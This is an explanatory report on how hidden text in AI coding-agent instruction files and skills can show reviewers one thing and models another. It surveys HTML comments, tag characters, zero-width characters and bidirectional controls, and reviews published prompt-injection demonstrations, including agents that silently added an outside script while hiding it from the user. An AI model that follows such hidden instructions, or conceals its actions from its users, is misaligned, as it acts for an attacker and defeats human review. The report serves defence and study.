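# Hidden text in AI agent instruction files: when the reviewer and the model read different text

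## What does it mean for a reviewer and a model to read different text?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on software. It opens and edits files, runs commands and checks the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two examples. An agent usually starts a session without any information about the project, so developers write what it needs in an instruction file, a text file that the agent loads as standing guidance. Most instruction files are kept in the project's repository, the shared store of its files and their history. A change to an instruction file often arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews and then accepts or rejects.

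The maintainer reads the file in a program that renders its stored characters for display, while the model receives the file's contents without that step. Usually both get the same words. When they do not, the maintainer can approve a line they had no chance to see, and every agent that later works in the project may act on it. Hidden text is text in the file that the reviewer's view omits or displays differently.

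### Instruction files and where they come from

The most widely shared format is AGENTS.md. Its website describes it as "a README for agents", after the README file that introduces a project to people, and reports that more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. The file is plain Markdown, a light notation in which a leading # makes a heading and asterisks make italics, and it has no required fields. It typically contains the commands that install and test the project, the project's code style and its rules for pull requests. Claude Code has its own file, CLAUDE.md, but according to Anthropic it reads AGENTS.md by default if a project has no CLAUDE.md. Rules files hold shorter guidance, which a developer can tie to particular folders or file types. A skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file of instructions, often with scripts beside it, that an agent loads when a task needs it.

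In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular and active repositories on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level of 26.3% of them. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars (users' bookmarks), the share was 59.6%. For projects with these files, the median length of the instructions is 818 words, and a tenth have more than 3,000 words, which is a lot for a reviewer to check line by line.

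Some of the text in these files comes from sources other than the maintainers. Zarzycki found that 15.8% of the files carried the signature of a command that makes an agent draft the file for its user. In 1.6%, a tool had written a block into the file by itself, as the development server of the web framework Next.js does. In 3.4%, a paragraph matched word for word with one in the files of at least two other owners, and 17.7% of the files began in a commit (a recorded change) that carried an AI agent's mark. About a third showed at least one of these traces. Zarzycki cautions that the traces do not establish which words a machine wrote, and that people or agents later edited four files in five. Still, a maintainer can easily be responsible for an instruction file containing paragraphs that nobody on the project typed.

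Skills spread further from their authors. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public repositories in July 2026, and 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection. Developers have no central package manager for skills, so they copy folders, and registries have grown up around this practice. The largest, skills.sh, indexes public GitHub repositories and ranks skills by number of installs (*@skills*, 2026). Its index covered 56,804 skill folders in July 2026. Installing a skill copies its folder onto the user's machine. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) compares such registries to app stores and calls SKILL.md "operational text" because its wording helps determine both when an agent uses the skill and what the agent then does.

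A byte-for-byte copy of a skill carries every character of the original, displayed or not, so hidden text spreads with the useful part without further effort from whoever put it there. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) reconstructed 2,193,119 adoptions of skills from repositories' histories and found that only 20.9% of copies follow a later edit of their source. One skill, a set of web design guidelines, reached 972 adopters over twelve generations of copies. Seddik's method often credits a catalogue that passed a skill on instead of the place a user actually took it from (it named the recorded source in 26.7% of the cases with a record), so these figures describe distribution better than authorship. Even so, if a maintainer removes a bad line at the source, most copies will probably keep it.

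### When an agent loads them

Codex builds its instructions at the start of every run. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it starts with a global file from the user's home folder, then adds the files it finds from the top of the project down to the current folder, stopping when they reach a size limit, 32 KiB by default. Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in the current folder and every folder above it at launch. It loads those in subfolders only when the model opens a file there.

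Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how agents load skills in stages. At startup, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the opening instructions that precede the user's first message. It loads the body of SKILL.md only when the model judges the skill relevant, and any further files only as needed. The model therefore reads a hidden sentence in a skill's description in every session, even when the skill isn't used, but reads one in the body only after judging the skill relevant.

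### From stored characters to a page, and to tokens

A text file stores characters as numbers. Unicode, the standard for digital text, assigns each character a number called its code point; capital A is 65 and the opening angle bracket is 60. *À la recherche du sens perdu* (2025) explains that an encoding called UTF-8 then writes each code point as one to four bytes, with the most common English characters taking one. The full sequence of characters in the file is its raw text. Unicode has many characters with no visible shape, including the line break and some that control how a program joins or orders the letters around them.

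To show a file to a reviewer, a display program first decodes the bytes into code points. If it presents Markdown as a page, it then interprets the markup, turning a leading # into large type and discarding anything marked as not for display. A font supplies a shape for each remaining character, and a layout step arranges the shapes on the screen to produce the rendered view. Text can disappear because the Markdown step discards it or because the font has nothing to draw for it. The layout step can also show characters in a different order from the stored one. A plain source view skips the Markdown step, so it keeps the text that step would discard, but it still depends on the font and the layout.

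The model's input comes from the same bytes that the reviewer's screen displays. The agent software reads the file, perhaps trims it or adds a heading, and places it in the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces an answer. A tokenizer splits that text into tokens, the numbered units a model processes, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. None of these steps involves displaying the text, so it makes no difference whether a character has a visible shape.

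A rare character also isn't lost because it lacks its own token. *Beyond Perplexity* (Moon, Oba and colleagues, 2026) notes that byte-level tokenizers let a model take in any Unicode text. When the vocabulary has no entry for a character, the tokenizer passes on its bytes one by one. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) estimates that such fallback bytes made up about 0.2% of the training tokens of Qwen3.8, an open-weight model. They came mostly from rare Chinese characters, some Korean syllables, emoji, control characters and scripts outside the vocabulary. An unusual character therefore takes up more tokens than a common one, but it still reaches the model. Whether the model can interpret it has to be tested separately.

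### A two-line example

Suppose a project has an AGENTS.md with one rule and one note about the file itself:

```markdown
Run the tests before you commit.

<!-- Last reviewed: 12 October 2026 -->
```

The second line is an HTML comment. GitHub's *Basic writing and formatting syntax* recommends this construction for content that should not appear on the rendered page, and maintainers use it for notes to each other. A visitor who opens the file on GitHub sees this:

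> Run the tests before you commit.

The file holds 73 characters, two of them line breaks, but the page displays only 32. No gap or mark on the page suggests that more than half of the file is missing.

A model given the raw text receives all 73. A Markdown program leaves the line out because of its bracket, exclamation mark and hyphens, but a tokenizer treats these as ordinary punctuation and the date after them like any other date. A model that has seen a great deal of HTML will probably recognize the line as a comment, but it still receives the text. However, agent software can remove comments before the model receives the file, as Claude Code does with some of those in CLAUDE.md.

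A review date is harmless, but any other text in the same place, including a second rule for the agent, would also be handled one way for the reviewer and another for the model.

### Why the agent's instructions are a sensitive place

A language model receives its instructions and its working material in one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In indirect prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing instructions in material that an agent will read during its normal work, so that the agent acts for that person instead of its user. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. "The maintainer and the agent read two different documents", Nakibly and Babo write. An outsider had filed a bug report that looked routine on the page, but its raw text also contained an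 HTML comment addressed to the agent that checks the project's incoming reports for duplicates. The comment's instructions would have exposed one of the project's access credentials.

Nakibly and Babo sort such cases by who writes the text and whose agent reads it. Anyone with an account can write a bug report, which the maintainers' agents read, while the maintainers write the README, which visitors' agents read. Instruction files share features of both. The maintainers are responsible for them, but an outsider can propose a change, and a skill can come from a stranger's catalogue. The agents that load these files belong to everyone who works in the repository, including the maintainers.

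Instruction files also carry more weight with a model than a bug report does. AI companies train models to rank their inputs, partly as a defence against injection. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" in which each instruction's authority depends on its source. Under OpenAI's rules, text returned by a tool, such as a web page or a file the agent has just opened, has no authority of its own. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) traces how instruction files enter this ranking. Claude Code places CLAUDE.md in a user message right after the system prompt, with a preamble telling the model that it "MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI also uses a user message, but without the emphasis. The training that helps a model disregard a planted line on a web page therefore does not help when the same line is in AGENTS.md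 and, if anything, makes the model more likely to follow it. Anthropic's own documentation, however, calls CLAUDE.md "context, not enforced configuration" and does not promise strict compliance.

Xu and Wu used outdated instructions to measure how much instruction files influence agents. They built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently followed one convention and the instruction file called for another, for example printing messages where the code used a logging library. Claude Code and Codex CLI each added a feature to every project four times, twice without further guidance and twice with one extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. The extra sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code where documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency.

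| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the instruction file | 90.1% | not given |
| Choices that followed the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Runs in which Claude Code reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs in which Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Claude Code nearly always reported in its final reply that the file and the code disagreed, but followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 runs without the sentence. The project's original tests failed after 17 of the 20 runs in which it rewrote working code.

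Xu and Wu attribute this to the file arriving as an instruction and the code arriving as tool output. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment did not isolate it, because only the extra sentence varied and the file stayed in the same place. A direct test would move the same line from the instruction file into ordinary tool output. Code also seldom gives commands. The agent had to infer a pattern from the code, whereas the extra sentence was an explicit request, which the agent might have followed even in tool output.

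The 90.1% is not a general rate of obedience either. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from real projects and analysed 732 runs. Agents acted on an obsolete test command in 78 of 80 runs, on an obsolete procedure in about two thirds, and on an obsolete code location in none, because the tasks never required it. Whether a line took effect depended more on the task than on the line. Every instruction in both studies was visible and written in good faith, so neither study measures what a model does with a hidden one. They do show that a line in an instruction file can lead an agent to act against the evidence of the surrounding code, if the task makes the line relevant.

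### How a reviewer can miss a line

A reviewer may be unable to see the text. If a pull request adds characters that have no shape, they are invisible in both the source view and the rendered page. In February 2026, *Scary Agent Skills*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated this by adding invisible instructions to a skill from OpenAI's curated collection. Even a careful reading of the file would not have found them. Anthropic advises users to audit skills from less-trusted sources, starting by reading the files. That is sensible advice, but it assumes that the reviewer's view shows every character.

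A reviewer may also have access to the text but use a view that omits it, as with the review date in the example. The "Code" button above the file on GitHub switches from the rendered page to the source, where the comment is visible. But nothing on the rendered page gives the reviewer a reason to press it.

Sometimes the text is visible on the screen, but no reviewer reads it. This may well be the most common failure. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in 2,246 popular repositories and found that 71.9% of the changes received no substantive review. The strongest AI review agents recovered only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised.

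Text is hidden only if the reviewer cannot see it or the chosen view omits it. Display warnings, scanners and text cleaning are meant to deal with hidden text. If a reviewer doesn't read a paragraph that is visible on the screen, the problem is attention, and revealing more characters would not solve it.

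## Which characters and markup can hide text from a reader?

Markup and invisible characters can hide text. The source view shows markup and everything inside it, but most invisible characters look blank both there and on the rendered page.

Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for three kinds of markup that can hide text (HTML comments, styling that hides elements, and text coloured like its background) and four kinds of character that can do the same (tag characters, zero-width characters, variation selectors and bidirectional controls). All seven have ordinary uses, so finding one in a file is weak evidence of bad intent.

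### Markup that keeps text off the page

Markdown files can contain HTML, including HTML comments like the review date in the earlier example. GitHub and other sites that render the file hide these comments unless they are inside a code block, which GitHub displays exactly as written.

Projects often use comments to guide contributors. A bug report template might include the comment "List the steps that led to the error", which a person sees while filling in the report but which does not appear on the page afterwards. Automated tools also use comments, and a code review bot may record its progress in one. Nakibly and Babo found that most hidden text consisted of notes to human editors, passages that someone had disabled without deleting, and tool markers of this kind. A tiny fraction was text for AI agents.

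Text can also be hidden with CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. A CSS rule can remove an element from the page or set its text at size zero, which web designers do for purposes such as menus that open on a click. The raw text still contains the hidden words, next to the rule that hides them. Whether the rendered page shows them depends on the site. GitHub strips such rules from the Markdown files it renders, so the text is visible there. Nakibly and Babo note that package registries, documentation sites and the preview panes of code editors may apply the rules to the same file. A maintainer on GitHub could then see a paragraph that is hidden from a visitor to a registry. Among instruction files, this probably matters most for skills, because a user may look at a skill on a catalogue's page before installing it.

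An author can also hide text by giving it the same colour as the page. GitHub displays formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting notation common in mathematics, and LaTeX has a command for colouring part of an equation. Unlike a comment, the hidden text still takes up room, so an attentive reader may notice a gap, and white text becomes legible when the reader switches to a dark theme. The source view shows both the words and the colour command.

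### Why a program draws nothing for some characters

Many characters can sit unnoticed in a file because Unicode gives them a property called "default ignorable". The Unicode Consortium's *Default Ignorable Code Points* defines these as code points that a program should ignore in display unless it explicitly supports them. They have no visible shape or width of their own, but they may affect the characters around them. The Consortium has reserved some code points that do not yet have a character, so that today's programs will also display nothing for invisible characters it adds later.

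If a font has no shape for a character, the program should draw a substitute, often an empty box, so that the reader knows something is missing. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* applies this rule to every character except blank spaces and default ignorable characters, which include zero-width joiners, bidirectional controls and variation selectors.

The rule keeps text readable. Persian text, for example, may contain an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining, and a program without support for Persian spelling should show the letters without boxes between them. Ishida (2011), in *Default ignorable code points*, complained to the web standards body W3C that dialog boxes, page titles and tooltips often displayed directional controls inappropriately, for example as empty boxes, and asked that the HTML standard forbid it. WebKit, the browser engine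 behind Safari, has a test page for default ignorable characters that passes "if you don't see anything below", so by that standard a browser that showed every invisible character to a reviewer would have a bug.

The property only concerns display, so it does not affect tokenizers. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) tested 130 invisible characters on ten tokenizers for their paper *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*. They wanted to mark documents with invisible characters so that the owner could later tell whether someone had trained a model on them, which would only work if the tokenizer kept the characters. Nine tokenizers kept all 130, and the tenth, from Google's small T5 model, dropped six.

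Tokenizers handle invisible characters about as easily as emoji. When Li and colleagues inserted a random invisible character or a random emoji after a letter, the invisible character added exactly one token in about 22% of cases and the emoji in about 21%, though invisible characters added four tokens more often than emoji did. All ten tokenizers belong to models from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably behave the same way because of the byte fallback described above, but their makers could choose otherwise, as the six characters missing from T5 show.

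### Zero-width characters, variation selectors and tag characters

Zero-width characters mostly help with line breaks and joining letters. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, describes the main ones. The zero-width space marks where a line may break in scripts such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put spaces between words. The zero-width joiner signals that two characters should be displayed with a closer connection, and the zero-width non-joiner signals that they should be kept apart.

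Persian spelling relies on the non-joiner. In the verb *mi-ravam*, "I go", the prefix and stem belong to one word, but a writer should neither join their letters nor put a full space between them. The non-joiner, which Iran's national character standard calls a "pseudo space", keeps the letters unjoined without adding a full space. A reader sees only its effect on the letters, so it is invisible between two English letters, which do not join anyway.

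The zero-width joiner also combines emoji. In an example from UnicodeFYI's *Default Ignorable*, a family emoji consists of five code points: a man, a joiner, a woman, a joiner and a girl. Programs that support the combination draw a single picture, while others show three separate people. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, a test of whether models act on invisible text, warns that deleting every zero-width character would damage such emoji and text in some Indian scripts, where the joiner selects particular letter forms.

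Zero-width characters are invisible in most programs, both on the rendered page and in the source view. They don't stand for letters, so a sentence written only in them would have to be in code, and the model would have to work out the code before it could read the sentence.

Variation selectors choose between forms of the character before them. For example, a selector after the double exclamation mark determines whether it appears as plain punctuation or as a colourful emoji. Other selectors choose registered variants of Chinese characters. The Unicode Consortium lists the pairs of character and selector that have a meaning. For an unlisted pair, a program should draw the plain character and nothing for the selector, so that older programs still show something sensible if the Consortium adds the pair later. The reader therefore sees a normal character in both the page and the source, whatever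 selector follows it in the raw text.

Tag characters were designed to mark the language of a stretch of plain text where no markup was available. Each is an invisible counterpart of a basic Latin letter, digit or sign. Markup languages are now used for this instead, and the Unicode Consortium has deprecated the original use, but the characters remain in the standard and now help encode certain flag emoji. The flag of England is encoded as a black flag followed by six tag characters, five that spell the region code "gbeng" and one that marks the end. A program that has no image for England's flag shows only the black flag.

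Outside a flag emoji, a run of tag characters is invisible on the page and, in most programs, in the source. Nakibly and Babo point out that it can spell out a whole message. Unlike with zero-width characters, the letters of the message are already in the raw text. Tag characters also have far fewer legitimate uses. No living language needs them for spelling, and flags that use them, such as England's, are unlikely to appear in a project's test commands.

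Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) wrote *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, a March proposal to the Unicode committee, in response to plans by other standards groups to store invisible metadata in variation selectors. They call a default ignorable character "misplaced" if a program cannot reasonably interpret it where it stands, such as a variation selector with no character to modify or a tag character outside a valid flag. They argue that programs should draw a misplaced character as a missing glyph, because it could otherwise hide information from users or carry a prompt injection.

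The change would preserve Persian spelling, family emoji and the flag of England, and it would end the rule of invisible display where invisibility does not help the reader. Freytag and colleagues proposed it for version 18.0 of the standard, which the Unicode Consortium scheduled for September (*Unicode 18.0.0 Beta*, 2026). When the beta came out in May, the Unicode Consortium (2026) conceded that its earlier wording on variation sequences had not been fully clear. A new rule in the standard would not change what reviewers see until the makers of browsers, editors and fonts implemented it.

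### Characters that change the order of text

Bidirectional controls are invisible characters that rearrange words on the screen more than they hide them. A single line can mix English, which runs from left to right, with Hebrew or Arabic, which run from right to left, as when an Arabic newspaper quotes an English phrase. Unicode's Bidirectional Algorithm works out the display order from the letters themselves. It sometimes gets the order wrong, for example with punctuation or a product name at the boundary between two languages, so Unicode also lets writers set the direction with these controls.

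Boucher and Anderson, in *Trojan Source*, illustrate the effect with three letters. Suppose a file stores them between a control that forces right-to-left display and another that ends it:

```text
Stored order:     [start right-to-left]  a  b  c  [end]
Displayed order:  c  b  a
```

The bracketed labels stand for control characters that most programs do not display. A person reads "c b a", but a model receives a, b and c in that order, with a control character before and after them, because a tokenizer processes text in stored order and does not apply the direction controls.

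The same mechanism can affect numbers, where the difference matters more than it does with three letters. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a person saw a sentence about sending money to account 1234, but the file stored the digits in reverse order. The machine translation into French asked for the money to go to account 4321. A reviewer looking for missing text would not have noticed the problem, because every digit was on the screen.

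The text-direction controls work only within a paragraph, because a line break ends their effect. They survive copying in most browsers and editors, so a developer can paste them into a file without knowing it. Not every editor's source view exposes them, because many source views apply the same direction rules as a rendered page.

### From spam filters to compilers

Fraudsters used invisible characters well before AI agents existed. *Fall of Giants* (2021) reports a 2018 phishing campaign in which zero-width characters inside web addresses got malicious emails past Microsoft's filters. Developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed similar characters in extortion emails the same year. *Fall of Giants* also tested zero-width characters on commercial machine-learning services that analyse text, and describes itself as the first study to do so.

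*Bad Characters* followed two months later with a broader test. Boucher and colleagues described four kinds of change that a reader would not notice: invisible characters, lookalike letters, reordering, and deletion, which uses control characters such as backspace to remove text from the display while the model still receives it. They tested these changes on eight models that translated text, detected toxic comments or did other common language tasks. The models included services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

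For each text, a search program tried one to five changes in different positions and kept those that did the most damage, using only the model's output. A single change could significantly reduce a model's performance, and three were enough to break most models. In one case, a toxicity detector rated an insult 96.8% toxic before the changes and 8.2% toxic after them, although a person would have seen the same insult both times. Boucher and colleagues also put 1,000 invisible characters into the title of their own paper.

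The 2021 attacks used invisible characters, which carried no message themselves, to garble text that people could still read easily, so that models misjudged it. Hidden text in an instruction file is a message to the model, so the model must be able to interpret it. *Bad Characters* established that undisplayed characters reach a model and change its output, but the models it tested did not follow instructions, so it could not establish that a model would follow hidden ones.

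*Trojan Source*, which appeared later in 2021, is the closer precedent because it involved a reviewer. Boucher and Anderson turned from language models to compilers, which translate source code into a form a computer can run. Most compilers accept bidirectional controls in comments and strings (passages of literal text), since a programmer may want to write Hebrew or Arabic there. Boucher and Anderson found that they could place these controls so that the code shown on screen was also valid but had a different meaning from the code the compiler read. A reviewer might see a security check that the compiler treated as part of a comment.

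Boucher and Anderson produced working examples in twelve languages, including C, JavaScript and Python. Each example looked like a program that would print nothing, but when it ran it printed "You are an admin." Human review of code from strangers is one of the main defences of open-source software, but a reviewer could read every line of these examples carefully and still approve the wrong program. Boucher and Anderson informed the affected companies and projects before publishing, and many then changed their compilers, editors and code hosts. *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, on the Trojan Source website, recommends that editors and hosts mark bidirectional controls with visual symbols or warnings.

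When Boucher and Anderson put invisible characters into function names, nearly all the compilers rejected the code, because a programming language has a grammar and a character in the wrong place is an error. An instruction file has no comparable safeguard, since any sequence of characters is valid Markdown. It also has no passages that a model ignores the way a compiler ignores comments. An attacker who targets a model therefore does not have to fit the hidden text to a syntax, but the model may not understand the text or act on it.

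*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies *Trojan Source* to the permission prompts that many coding agents show before they run a command. If the command contains bidirectional controls, the user may approve something other than what is on the screen. As with instruction files, the text is stored in one order and displayed in another.

### Lookalike letters

A reader can also mistake visible text for something else. The Latin letter *a* and a Cyrillic letter look identical in most fonts but have different code points. When Boucher and colleagues replaced one *a* in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter, Google Translate produced the Russian word for "father". Ordinary Latin letters can cause the same confusion. In July 2000, fraudsters registered an address that looked like paypal.com but had a capital *I* in place of the small *l*.

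In code, two functions can then seem to have the same name. Boucher and Anderson wrote two versions of a function called sayHello, one with a Cyrillic letter in its name, and the trick worked in ten of the twelve languages. The Rust compiler also produced the program, but warned about confusable letters from mixed scripts.

Lookalike characters can't conceal a sentence in an instruction file, so they aren't hidden text in the narrow sense of text missing from the reviewer's view. They would likely be used in names. If a file tells an agent to install a package or consult a web address, one lookalike letter could lead the agent to a different package or site, and the line would still look right to a reviewer. The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of confusable characters for programs that check for this, and announced significant revisions to the list for version 18.0.

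### The same character in different programs

No character is invisible everywhere. Whether a person sees a character depends on the font, the program and sometimes the text around it. Font designers can give any character a visible shape, and some fonts do so for a word processor's "show hidden characters" mode.

To choose characters for their marks, Li and colleagues tested the 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories. They displayed each one in a terminal (a text-only command window), a text document and a CSV file (a simple kind of table). They discarded characters that had a visible shape in any of these, as the Arabic number sign does, or that disturbed the layout, as some bidirectional controls do. This left 130 characters.

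The figure of 130 applies only to those three settings, and Li and colleagues caution that "invisibility may be context-dependent". For example, one control that forces left-to-right order has no effect on an English sentence but would scramble an Arabic one. The figure also doesn't cover every invisible character, because the test left out variation selectors, which belong to a different Unicode category. The 97 tag characters make up a large part of the 235.

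Whether the 130 characters survived depended on the program. All of them survived when Li and colleagues posted them on GitHub, Wikipedia, Reddit and LinkedIn and copied them back. In a PDF, only 20 stayed invisible and could still be extracted, and with another font the file kept only 2. Copying from Evince recovered all 20, while copying from Acrobat Reader recovered 6 and copying from Firefox recovered none. The GitHub result is the most relevant to instruction files because it means that publishing a file there does not remove the hidden characters.

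Li and colleagues also asked three chatbots to repeat text containing the characters. DeepSeek reproduced all 130. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, did the same when the text was typed into the chat, but wrote out the characters' codes when the text came in a file. ChatGPT reproduced 32 from typed text and 33 from a file, and Li and colleagues attribute the missing characters to filtering. A chatbot may also fail to repeat a character that its model did receive, so these counts are lower limits on how many characters reached the models.

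Code editors displayed the *Trojan Source* examples differently when Boucher and Anderson opened them in October 2021. Visual Studio Code showed the misleading version on all three operating systems they tried, as did GitHub's website in Chrome and Firefox. Notepad++ drew a symbol for each control character. Sublime Text left the characters in their stored order. Emacs displayed underscores on a Mac but the misleading version on Windows and Ubuntu. Two reviewers could have opened the same file and seen different code, and only one of them would have had a reason to be suspicious. Several of these programs have since added warnings.

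The table shows how each kind usually behaves, with lookalike letters included for comparison. "Source view" means an editor or web page that shows the Markdown source but has no mode for hidden characters.

| Kind | Ordinary use | Rendered page | Source view | Raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Notes to editors, template guidance, tool markers | Nothing | Visible | The note between its marks |
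| Styling that hides elements | Menus, panels for certain screen sizes | Nothing if the site applies the style; ordinary text on GitHub | Visible | The text and a style rule |
| Text coloured like its background | Colour in formulas | A blank area, until the background changes | Visible | The text and a colour command |
| Tag characters | Flags such as England's; formerly language labels | Nothing, or part of a flag | Usually nothing | Invisible counterparts of letters, digits and signs |
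| Zero-width characters | Thai line breaks, Persian spelling, family emoji | Only their effect on neighbouring characters | Usually the same as the page | Characters that do not stand for letters |
| Variation selectors | Emoji or plain form, variants of Chinese characters | A normal character, sometimes in another form | Usually the same as the page | The character and a selector after it |
| Bidirectional controls | Hebrew or Arabic mixed with English | All the text, possibly in another order | Depends on the editor | The text in stored order, with controls |
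| Lookalike letters | Writing in other alphabets | A letter that the reader takes for another | The same as the page | A different code point |

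## What have tests on rules files and skills shown?

Between March 2025 and February 2026, security researchers published four demonstrations of how coding agents or their models respond to hidden text in instruction files. The researchers planted the text themselves, so the results are evidence of what can happen but don't measure how often it does.

### A rules file in Cursor and GitHub Copilot

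The company Pillar Security published the earliest test in March 2025. In *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, Karliner (2025) named the hidden-text technique "Rules File Backdoor" and demonstrated it on Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent, and on GitHub's coding assistant Copilot.

Cursor usually keeps a project's rules files in a folder inside the project. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the file in the demonstration appeared to tell the agent to follow best practices for HTML5. Invisible characters in the same file carried instructions to add a script from an outside site to the end of every file, without mentioning it to the user. The hidden text also described the script as a security measure required by company policy.

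Karliner then asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page. The agent included the script in the page and did not mention the script in its reply. Copilot did the same when Pillar repeated the demonstration.

It is unclear which characters carried the message. Tag characters seem more likely than the zero-width joiners and bidirectional markers Karliner mentions, because neither of those stands for letters. Karliner's reference list includes an encyclopedia entry on tag characters and a tool for finding them. One link title in the list also contains tag characters, which spell out a request for any AI reading the page to provide emoji and a joke about getting hacked. A person sees only the title.

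Karliner does not name the model or say how many runs there were, so a reader cannot tell whether the agents obeyed every time or only in the recorded attempts. The hidden text also combined an instruction, a cover story and an order to keep quiet, and Karliner did not test these separately. A model might have refused the instruction to add a stranger's script if it had appeared alone. Karliner also did not test the same text in visible form, which would have shown whether hiding it made the model more or less likely to obey.

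A larger test supports part of Karliner's result. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes an automated framework that loaded a poisoned rules file into Cursor or Copilot, gave the assistant an ordinary coding task and recorded the commands it ran. The attacks succeeded at similar rates in TypeScript and Python projects, and they worked with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Cursor's automatic choice of model. Karliner's result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But the test measured the influence of rules files in general, and a plainly worded rule can have that influence too.

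### Can users be responsible for text they are not shown?

Pillar told Cursor about the problem on 26 February 2025. On 6 March, Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent more detail and another demonstration the next day, but on 8 March Cursor maintained that its product had no vulnerability. Pillar wrote to GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. Karliner published the findings on 18 March.

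GitHub's answer was about the agent's output, and it is partly convincing for this demonstration. The script was visible in the finished page, so a developer who read the page before accepting it could have asked where the script came from. Karliner also advises developers to check generated code for unexpected outside references.

Other effects would be harder to catch. Karliner suggests that a malicious rule could ask for weak encryption or for a login check with a subtle flaw, and either might look like an ordinary mistake. The rule would also apply to every later session for everyone on the project, and an attacker might need only one bad result to get past review. If the agent runs a command instead of writing code, the damage may be done before anyone reviews it.

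A more basic problem with Cursor's answer is that users can only review what a program displays, and Karliner found that the characters were invisible even in GitHub's pull request approval process. That left maintainers to either trust the file's source or open the file in a tool that reveals such characters, such as Pillar's free scanner. Few people would use such a tool unless they already suspected something. The file under review may also not contain all of the agent's instructions. According to Anthropic, a CLAUDE.md file can import other files, which can import more, up to four steps away.

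The vendors have a good argument for making users responsible for reviewing rules files they can read, but users can't review text that the editor doesn't display. Developers choose to add a rules file to a project, as they would a software library, and the maker of an editor does not vouch for every library. A malicious rule in plain words might have worked just as well, and Cursor could hardly promise to recognize every such rule. But a vendor can mark characters that have no visible shape without judging anyone's intentions.

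Soon afterwards, on 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its website now warns users about files with hidden Unicode text, and referred readers to Pillar's research. Cursor responded more slowly, if at all. The following January, the survey *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) still rated Cursor's risk as critical, partly because Cursor processed a project's rules file without validation.

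### Tag characters in Windsurf

In August 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of posts about flaws in AI tools on his blog, Embrace The Red. *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, four of them about invisible instructions. Those four cover Google's coding agent Jules, Sourcegraph's Amp, Amazon Q Developer and the AI code editor Windsurf.

Rehberger found that one model in Windsurf could perceive tag characters but did not interpret them as instructions. To follow instructions hidden in these characters, a model must receive them, connect each one with the ordinary letter it mirrors, and treat the resulting words as a request.

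Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* reports that the latest Gemini models followed invisible instructions "quite reliably", and that Google had not fixed this in the model or its programming interface more than a year after the first report. Amazon Q runs on Anthropic's models, which were also known to interpret tag characters, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*. An application therefore tends to inherit the weakness from its model unless its developer addresses it. Sourcegraph did so, according to the title of Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, which calls the flaw "fixed".

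In an editor that offers several models, the risk from the same file can therefore change when the user switches models. A reviewer who tests a suspicious file with one model and sees nothing happen has learned little about how the other models would respond.

The finding describes one model's behaviour at one time, so even that model might behave differently in another test. An explanation of the encoding elsewhere in its input, for example, might have changed the outcome. Graves later tested this possibility on other models, giving them anything from no hint to the full decoding rules. Readable text could steer Windsurf. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) reports that the editor, running a model called SWE-1, followed instructions contained in a file name after the name was added to the user's prompt.

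Windsurf told Tenable, a security company, that the problem was partly mitigated by VS Code's Workspace Trust feature, which asks whether the user trusts whoever wrote the files in a folder. The decision again falls to the user, who may not know what the files contain. Another security company, HiddenLayer (2025), told Windsurf on 1 August that injected instructions could make its editor send a secret to an outside address, even with automatic execution switched off. HiddenLayer wrote again two weeks later, had still heard nothing by 18 September, and published in October.

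### An altered copy of a published skill

In February 2026, Rehberger moved from testing code editors to testing skills. The post on Embrace The Red begins with a small skill written for the test. One line contained instructions in Tag characters to print a set phrase and run a command, and the agent did both.

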